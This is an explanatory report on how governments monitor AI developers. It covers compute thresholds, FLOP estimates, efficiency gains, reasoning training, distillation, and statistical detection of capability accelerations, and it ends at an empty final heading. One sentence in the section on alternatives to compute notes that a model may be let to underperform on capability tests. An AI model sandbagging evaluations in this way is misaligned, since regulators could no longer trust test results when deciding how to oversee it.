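# Detecting Qualitative Shifts in AI Capability: What Monitoring of Developers Sees Beyond Compute

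## What regulators count, and what they may miss

Monitoring of AI developers means finding out which companies are building the most capable AI systems, and what those systems can do, early enough for a government to act. Most monitoring today relies on counting inputs, such as the computation used to train a model, the chips a company owns, the electricity its data centres use and the money it spends. These scale measures work well when AI improves mainly because developers use more of these inputs, but less well when a new design or training method changes what a system can do while the inputs barely change. A *qualitative shift* is a change in capability that an observer would not have expected from the growth in scale measures. It is unclear whether current monitoring would detect one.

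Lawmakers have relied on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, more than on any other measure of scale.

### Counting operations

Regulators count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by showing it text and making small adjustments to the parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well. Nearly all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, so a count of operations captures nearly all of it.

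A FLOP total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

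Nobody has to watch the chips to get an estimate. For the standard kind of language model two numbers are enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 has a simple origin. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out afterwards how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, which makes four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

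6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, which is equivalent to 200,000 A100 chips running at full rated speed for a week. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines that also fits the formula. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

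Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they actually reached. The same guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which implies that the chips ran at roughly half their rated speed. Because the two methods use different records, a wide gap between their results would suggest that one is wrong. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, therefore recommends that developers report both figures.

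People agree less about which operations belong in the total. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then refine it in shorter rounds of post-training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because post-training used so little compute. It usually took about 1% as much as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Within about a year, the narrower view had become harder to defend. Erben and colleagues, Heim among them, cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. They now advise counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to changing the finished model's parameters.

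### Why this number became the trigger

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a developer. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

The case for such a line starts from *scaling laws*, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, or its error in predicting text. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute increases. Capability tends to rise as loss falls, but less smoothly. According to the law-journal article, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for exactly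 right answers will show a leap where the underlying improvement was gradual. The article responds that exactly right answers are often what people care about.

A rough correlation with capability would not have been enough to make compute a useful measure, but compute also has practical advantages. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before training begins, when there is no model yet to test. The companies that rent out chips can check the figure from their own records without seeing the model's design or data. FLOP totals can also be compared across different makes of chip. Finally, cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and counting only the final run. A high threshold therefore exempts students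 and small firms.

The alternatives to compute have advantages in principle but are harder to use in practice. Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly, but they require a trained model and a lot of work, and a company can choose its tests or let the model underperform on them. The number of users is unknown until after release. *Effective compute*, which multiplies physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, accounts for better methods, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, and publishing it could expose a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler also consider the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parameters and the operations between them, but set it aside because it is hard to quantify and its effects often come in steps. Those are sound reasons for a regulator who wants a simple trigger, but they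 leave the trigger without a measure of one of the most likely sources of a qualitative shift.

### A filter, and the objection to it

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out the few models worth examining. Test results would then determine what, if anything, the developers of those models have to do. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out online platforms with 45 million monthly users for closer scrutiny, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

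*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, made the same case to a wider audience. It argued that if regulators stopped using compute to filter models, they would have to demand dangerous-capability tests of every new model, and only the largest companies could pay for them.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks the filter is unsound. She argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold will soon stop indicating the level of risk it did when legislators chose it. She adds that none of the policies justified its threshold. Her evidence comes mostly from small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms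 BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer on a public leaderboard, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

These comparisons prove less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, they compare parameters rather than compute. Falcon had about twenty-two times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Llama still did better despite that gap. Second, and more seriously, Hooker's examples mostly compare a newer small model with an older or weaker large one. Compute can still work as a filter for frontier models in those cases. It would fail if a small model overtook the best large model of its time, but Transformer replied that the frontier language models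 had consistently been the ones that used the most compute.

Hooker's argument about architecture is harder to answer. Forecasts of what models could do with more compute, based on the designs in use before 2012, would have failed once convolutional neural networks (the design that transformed image recognition) arrived. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, changed the relationship between compute and capability again in 2017. Hooker expects the next large gain in efficiency to need an entirely different design, and she writes that a new architecture can make any existing threshold irrelevant. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on her essay, also warns that developers may learn to stay under the threshold without making anything safer.

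Heim and Koessler grant much of this. They accept that another approach might one day replace deep learning, or that pre-training might come to matter less. But they expect any such change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. They also think post-training is unlikely to make a model more capable than others that used orders of magnitude more compute.

Gradual change now looks like the weaker part of their case. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 Erben and colleagues told the Commission that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and that they would probably have written different recommendations a year earlier. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability empirically false at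 the frontier.

Compute thresholds still have a role, though a more modest one. Ansari regards them as a useful pre-screen. Erben and colleagues want regulators to use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to mark a fixed level of capability, and therefore recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Some adjustment is hard to avoid because a fixed threshold also catches too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A list of 165 models may not help a regulator spot the unusual one.

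### Four ways for capability to move without the count

Four kinds of change can make a count of operations misleading, and the phrase "better algorithms" is too loose to distinguish them. Each leaves different traces, which an observer would have to look for in different places.

A *jump in efficiency* lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Cleaner data can cause one, and so can distillation, in which a small model learns from examples generated by a large one. Efficiency is always improving, and people have tried to measure how fast. An improvement becomes a qualitative shift when it is much faster than the trend.

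A developer can also find a *new way to use compute*. The clearest case is inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a question rather than when it learns. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. No existing threshold counts this compute. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that compensates at inference, though these figures are illustrative. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, however, that returns plateau and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the inference compute might find no good use for most of it. Adding inference compute to the threshold would also be difficult, because the total would then depend on how people use a model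 as well as on the model itself.

A *new architecture* changes the operations themselves. A FLOP in one design may not add as much capability as a FLOP in another, so even an accurate count can be a poor measure of capability. Even modest redesigns can make FLOPs harder to count. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token through only some of its parameters, and Hooker found no clear rule on whether to count all the experts or only the active ones.

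The last kind of gain comes from *tools and software around the model*. Engineers give a finished model a search engine, a memory, the ability to run programs, or other copies of itself to work with, and the resulting system can do things the model alone could not. This adds little or nothing to training compute. Often a customer builds the software instead of the developer, so the gain falls outside any report the developer files.

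Advances tend to mix these. OpenAI's o1, for example, uses compute in a new way when it answers, but it first needed a new kind of training to make use of that compute.

### Missing the developer, or missing the change

Critics of compute thresholds often treat two complaints as one. The first is that a company could build something dangerous while staying below the threshold, so no regulator would look at it. The second is that a company well above the threshold could report its compute as required, but regulators couldn't tell from that figure that its latest model differs in kind from earlier ones.

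DeepSeek, which developed R1, is an example of a developer that a count can miss. R1 started from an earlier model that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, and adding post-training on the scale that Erben and colleagues cite still leaves the total below the threshold. Yet R1 came close to o1 on published tests of mathematics and programming. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect more cases like it. If each further increase in compute brings less improvement, the lead of very large models over small ones shrinks, and developers with little money can build models near the frontier. The paper bases this conclusion on a model that assumes diminishing returns, so the conclusion depends on that assumption.

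However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) observes that researchers need compute to discover better methods as well as to apply them, since they have to run experiments, some of them on large models. A small company can copy a published method cheaply, but finding one first is harder. This suggests that qualitative shifts will more often originate at companies already on the regulator's list. Large developers also tend to put efficiency gains into bigger models instead of cutting their spending, as Erben and colleagues note, and that keeps them above the compute threshold.

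For those companies, the second complaint is the one that matters. OpenAI was on every list when it built o1, and a regulator could not have learned what was new in the model from whether it had crossed 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold shows only whether a model has crossed it. Even the exact totals would not distinguish two models that used the same amount of compute, if one were a larger version of last year's design and the other worked on a new principle.

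Missed developers and missed changes in capability call for different remedies. To catch a missed developer, a regulator can lower the compute threshold, monitor chip purchases, or use a second route such as the one in the AI Act, which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. None of these helps with a missed change, which requires information about the model itself, from tests, the developer's reports or its employees. Erben and colleagues propose a check that combines compute with such information. Regulators would compare each model's reported compute with its test scores and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its compute. This requires honest reports, meaningful test scores, and a fair idea of how much capability to expect from a given amount of compute that year.

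## How capability rises without more counted compute

The capability to expect from a given amount of compute changes every year, as developers learn to get more out of each operation and shift work to places where regulators don't count it. Somala, Ho and Krier (2025), who examined compute thresholds for the research institute Epoch AI, report that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when European officials drafted the AI Act. That made the total easy to interpret, but they now see three problems with it. Some kinds of training add far more capability per FLOP than others. Developers spend compute on work that falls outside the usual sum of pre-training and post-training. And once people start using a model, its abilities also depend on the tools and computing time they give it.

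### Better pre-training

The usual compute count includes every operation in the final pre-training run. It omits the experiments that led to the training method, and it does not reflect how much capability the method gets from each operation.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it built R1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. The FLOP formula gives nearly the same ratio, about eleven to one. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two companies used different data, so nobody can credit the whole difference in compute to one method.

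If a new method reaches the same result as an old one with a third of the operations, its efficiency gain is 3, and each physical FLOP counts as three FLOPs of effective compute.

Suppose a capability needed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, at some starting date, and efficiency then improves threefold every year. After three years the gain is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the same capability needs

10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

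If efficiency improves sixfold every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would need only about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP three years later, a 216-fold reduction. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, the cost of the final training run would fall from $7 million to about $32,000, or to about $260,000 if efficiency improves threefold a year. A developer can also keep its spending constant and train a more capable model. After three years, a 10^25 FLOP run would achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the starting date at the slower rate, or 2.2 × 10^27 at the faster one.

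Epoch AI notes that if this were the only route, policymakers could handle it by updating the threshold periodically. The other routes are harder to handle because they change what the total consists of.

### Training a model to reason

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that comes after pre-training. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The usual compute count includes this training, but adds it to the pre-training total as if every FLOP added the same amount of capability.

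Epoch AI compares GPT-4o, a conventional OpenAI model, with o1-high, the o1 reasoning model at a high-effort setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely raised the scores. But OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch isn't certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. The gains also reflect two changes, since o1-high had more training and uses more compute on each answer.

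DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because the scores come from a single training run. The model scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, early in its reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. According to Epoch, the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. A regulator who looked only at total training compute would have seen an increase of about 20%, which is small compared with the tenfold steps between thresholds. R1-Zero also learned to produce longer reasoning, so some of its gain depends on compute at the time of use.

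This gap in the count may not stay the same size. Epoch reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal. After that, reasoning training could not keep growing at that pace without noticeably raising the usual compute total. Epoch concludes instead that the total becomes a worse guide as reasoning training takes a larger share, but this assumes that each FLOP of reasoning training stays unusually productive at larger scales.

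The compute thresholds that Epoch examined don't count the compute used to build *reward models*, which developers train separately to grade a model's attempts during reasoning training. Developers may generate millions of answers to train them. OpenAI researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier".

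### Learning from a larger model

Distillation uses compute to train a large "teacher" model, to generate the teacher's output probabilities for a small "student" model to imitate, and to train the student. The usual count includes only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used the same technique to produce its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth.

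Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the student model learns from text that another model has written. The 2023 US executive order, unlike the AI Act, left out the compute used to generate that text. This compute can be substantial. Using GPT-4o to generate data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, and that figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o. Epoch AI adds that synthetic data is getting harder to define. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate whole practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and existing rules are unclear about how to count that.

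Distillation can make an existing capability achievable with less compute, but somebody has to train the teacher model first. Anson Ho makes this point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and warns that the idea of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models, because so much of their apparent efficiency comes from compute that someone else used. A regulator who counts only the student model's FLOP is therefore more likely to miss a developer that is catching up than one that reaches a capability first. The exception would be a company that distils its own unreleased models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 got part of its ability from the larger GPT-4.5 in this way.

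### More computing time, and better tools

Thresholds ignore inference compute, so a developer can increase it without adding to the count. Ansari lists other ways to build a strong model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one, but these still involve some training.

Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut inference compute roughly tenfold. Running models is also getting cheaper. The paper estimates that, after adjusting for better hardware, algorithmic progress lowers the price of open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score by a factor of about 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Ordinary customers may therefore soon be able to afford as much reasoning as only a large laboratory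 can afford now.

The software around a model, its *harness*, adds nothing to training compute either. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, in which Anthropic surrounds its Claude model with programming tools, and o3, which scored substantially higher with tools than without. It warns that the gap between a bare model and the same model in a well-designed harness may widen as harnesses improve. A regulator reading a test score therefore needs to know which harness the tester used.

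### How fast the requirement falls

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The compute needed would fall tenfold in about two years at the lowest rate and in less than seven months at the highest.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate by fitting a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from 38 benchmarks on one scale and compares them with training compute. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk.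 It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the gain with data and model size held fixed.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms only, at fixed data and size | 1.6× | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
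| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training (a personal best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with known capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a forecast of 20× |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 estimate stops before reasoning models and leaves out post-training, while MIRI's includes both. MIRI also measures *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, which distillation and published methods speed up. Leading developers may make new capabilities possible at a different rate. A sustained 60× a year would be very hard to believe, because after three years a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would need about 4.6 × 10^19, or less than two days on a single A100 running at full rated speed.

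The methods are fragile too. A line drawn through the most efficient models relies on a handful of points, and a single pair can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be an efficiency gain of about 244 million times. The statistical models use larger datasets but need stronger assumptions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this could badly distort the result, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Developers may also train for the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

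The *Rosetta Stone* calculation shows how much can depend on one number. It assumes that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much capability rises as compute grows, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. Each family has just four models, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×, each year. If *k* is estimated from the Llama 3.1 family alone, it falls to 0.12 and the yearly gain rises to about 20×.

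I would not want a regulator to set a threshold from any single row of the table.

 Several independent approaches do agree that the requirement falls several times over each year, and that much seems safe to plan around.

The name "algorithmic progress" may also be misleading. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A gain of 10× a year implies that efficiency rose roughly a millionfold between them, yet Ho observes that the two designs don't look very different. He thinks better data explains much of the gain. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by separating the effect of better models (GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2) from that of better open datasets over the same years. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach's low figure at fixed data is consistent with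 this. If data matters this much, an observer who studies only model designs will miss much of the progress. Spending on data might be a better clue. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

### Steps or a steady flow

The gains behind a yearly rate may come from a few large inventions rather than smooth improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the roughly 22,000× efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a 2× gain. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM (an earlier design that processes text one token at a time) to the transformer, gave only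 7.9×. Even with generous allowances for better data and other factors they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100×.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives an advantage of 352×. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which is to increase data and parameters in equal proportion, contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total.

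The arithmetic is correct, but the headline result extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which stayed below 10^17 FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs could also narrow the gap with transformers. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930× instead of 3,360×, though the share from scale-dependent changes is again close to 90%. Sanderson and colleagues provide some independent support closer to the tested scales. They used the original 2017 translation experiments to estimate the transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, compared with 77× from Gundlach and colleagues at 2017 levels of compute.

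The finding about data can be reconciled with this, because Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. A rare change of architecture could have produced the largest single gain, with better data producing most of the gains after it.

A sudden invention can look like gradual progress in the trend. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but developers gained its benefits over years, as their compute budgets grew about fourfold annually. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers. A steady upward line can therefore come from one old invention and rising budgets, while a promising new design may look unremarkable in a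 small test.

Reasoning models arrived more abruptly. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1-high 2.28. Based on the average Llama slope, a conventional model would have needed about 20 times more training compute to close that gap. The slopes of the individual families give a range of 13 to 70 times. Ho cites an estimate of roughly 10× for the gain from early reasoning models. Both the 10× and 20× figures exceed a year of progress at the central rate of 6× a year, yet OpenAI released the two models only about seven months apart.

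### Whether the largest developers still come first

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and reply that the big gains still appear first at the biggest companies, so counting compute points regulators to the right ones. The history of reasoning models supports them. OpenAI released o1 before DeepSeek released R1. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2, so developers needed a strong base model first. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, large developers also gain more from the same invention, since algorithmic progress since the LSTM may amount to only 20× at a scale as small as 10^16 FLOP.

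Regulators may not have much time, though, before other companies catch up with the leader. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present capability in about two years if efficiency improves 3× a year, and in about fifteen months at 6×. *The Closing Window* warns that as the compute requirement falls, dangerous training could move to small clusters that nobody monitors. In the extreme case, where one consumer graphics chip is enough, counting compute would become unworkable.

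Many of the methods used in frontier models could have been developed with little compute. Peter Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could have developed about half of them. Nine needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. University researchers led some of the work, including FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in transformers.

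Barnett's method probably underestimates the compute that innovation requires. Papers leave out failed experiments, and proving that an idea works at full scale can take far more compute than the first demonstration. He covers neither post-training nor the secret methods of closed laboratories. Among new methods that used a significant amount of compute, the amount is also rising by about 2.5× a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would favour large companies more than the past record does.

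Even so, the catalogue exposes a weakness in the reply. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which any list of large developers would have included, but counting Google's compute would not have led a regulator to that machine.

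## Finding a break in the trend of capability scores

An observer who misses the invention of a new method may still notice its effect on test results. If AI models have been improving steadily and then start to improve faster, something about how they are developed has probably changed. To find such a break in the trend, the observer needs a measure of capability that keeps its meaning for years, and enough new models to distinguish a faster pace from chance.

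### Jumps on a single test

Researchers first argued about sudden changes in scores on individual tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

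Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time will score 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was exact match. They also produced jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

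Later work supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared scores with a model's pre-training loss instead of its size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Since pre-training compute has grown about fourfold a year, the method might give a year's warning, but only for a task the forecaster already has in mind.

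This dispute is about what happens as models grow, whereas a qualitative shift is a departure from what we would expect from growth. A leap on one test is weak evidence of a qualitative shift, because steady improvement can also produce such a leap.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test also has a short useful life, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many tests into one score per model. It uses the *Rosetta Stone* method of Ho and colleagues, which rests on one equation:

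score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On an imaginary benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2, GPT-4o, whose estimated ability is 1.77, should score about 28%, and o1-high, at 2.28, about 75%. If the difficulty were 0 and the slope unchanged, both models would score above 99%, and if it were 4, both would score below 1%. The same gap in ability can therefore produce a large difference in scores or almost none, depending on the benchmark.

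The abilities and difficulties have to be inferred from the scores. A computer starts with all of them at zero, predicts every score, and adjusts the numbers until the squared errors are as small as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the method depends on models that took several of the same tests to link the rest. The scale would fit the data equally well if it were stretched or shifted, so they fixed one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

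On this scale the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which the frontier has recently gained about 15 points a year.

A single score per model hides some differences. Claude models, for example, tend to do better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. A large advance in one field could go unnoticed in the average. So when Anthropic claimed unusual hacking skills for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

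### Testing for a change in slope

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimating the breakpoint's date and both slopes from the data. They measure the acceleration by dividing the later slope by the earlier one, and count a ratio above a chosen threshold, such as 2, as a detection.

They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. When the pace of all models doubled and the noise was moderate, the method found the change within two to three months. The amount of noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

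The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

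The simulations also assumed plentiful data, with between 40 and 120 new models a year. Only some of those would set a new record, and a regulator interested in one company has far fewer models to work with.

### Why detection takes months

A simple calculation shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the frontier gains 1.25 ECI points a month, which matches the recent 15 points a year, and the rate then doubles to 2.5. Every month the frontier moves another 1.25 points above the old trend line. Individual models don't fall exactly on a line, so suppose they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. An observer who waits until the gap is twice the scatter will wait

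(2 × 2) ÷ (2.5 − 1.25) = 3.2 months

After 3.2 months, a new model still has only a 50% chance of scoring high enough to raise the alarm, because the scatter can push its score either way. A lower threshold would bring more false alarms. If the scatter is normally distributed, about one model in 44 will clear even the current threshold by luck when nothing has changed, so an observer who checks 20 models a year would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in that year.

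The delay depends heavily on the assumptions. If progress speeds up by only 20%, the gap grows by 0.25 points a month and takes 16 months to reach 4 points. If the pace doubles but the scatter is 4 points, the delay is 6.4 months. A scatter of 2 points may well be too low for a single model. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. For the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135, the interval is 124 to 137.

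The calculation also assumes that a new frontier model comes out on exactly the right day. If developers release one every three months, the first model after the break will score only 3.75 points above the old line on average, just short of the bar, so the observer has to wait for the next model, six months after the break.

Unreleased models make the delay longer. If developers always hold a finished model back for three months, detection takes 6.2 months. It takes even longer if they start holding models back just as progress speeds up, because outsiders compare a model with the old trend line on its release date, and that line rises by 3.75 points while the model is kept secret. A model must then be finished 6.2 months after the break to stand out, and the public sees it at 9.2 months, six months later than if there were no release delay.

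### The acceleration of 2024

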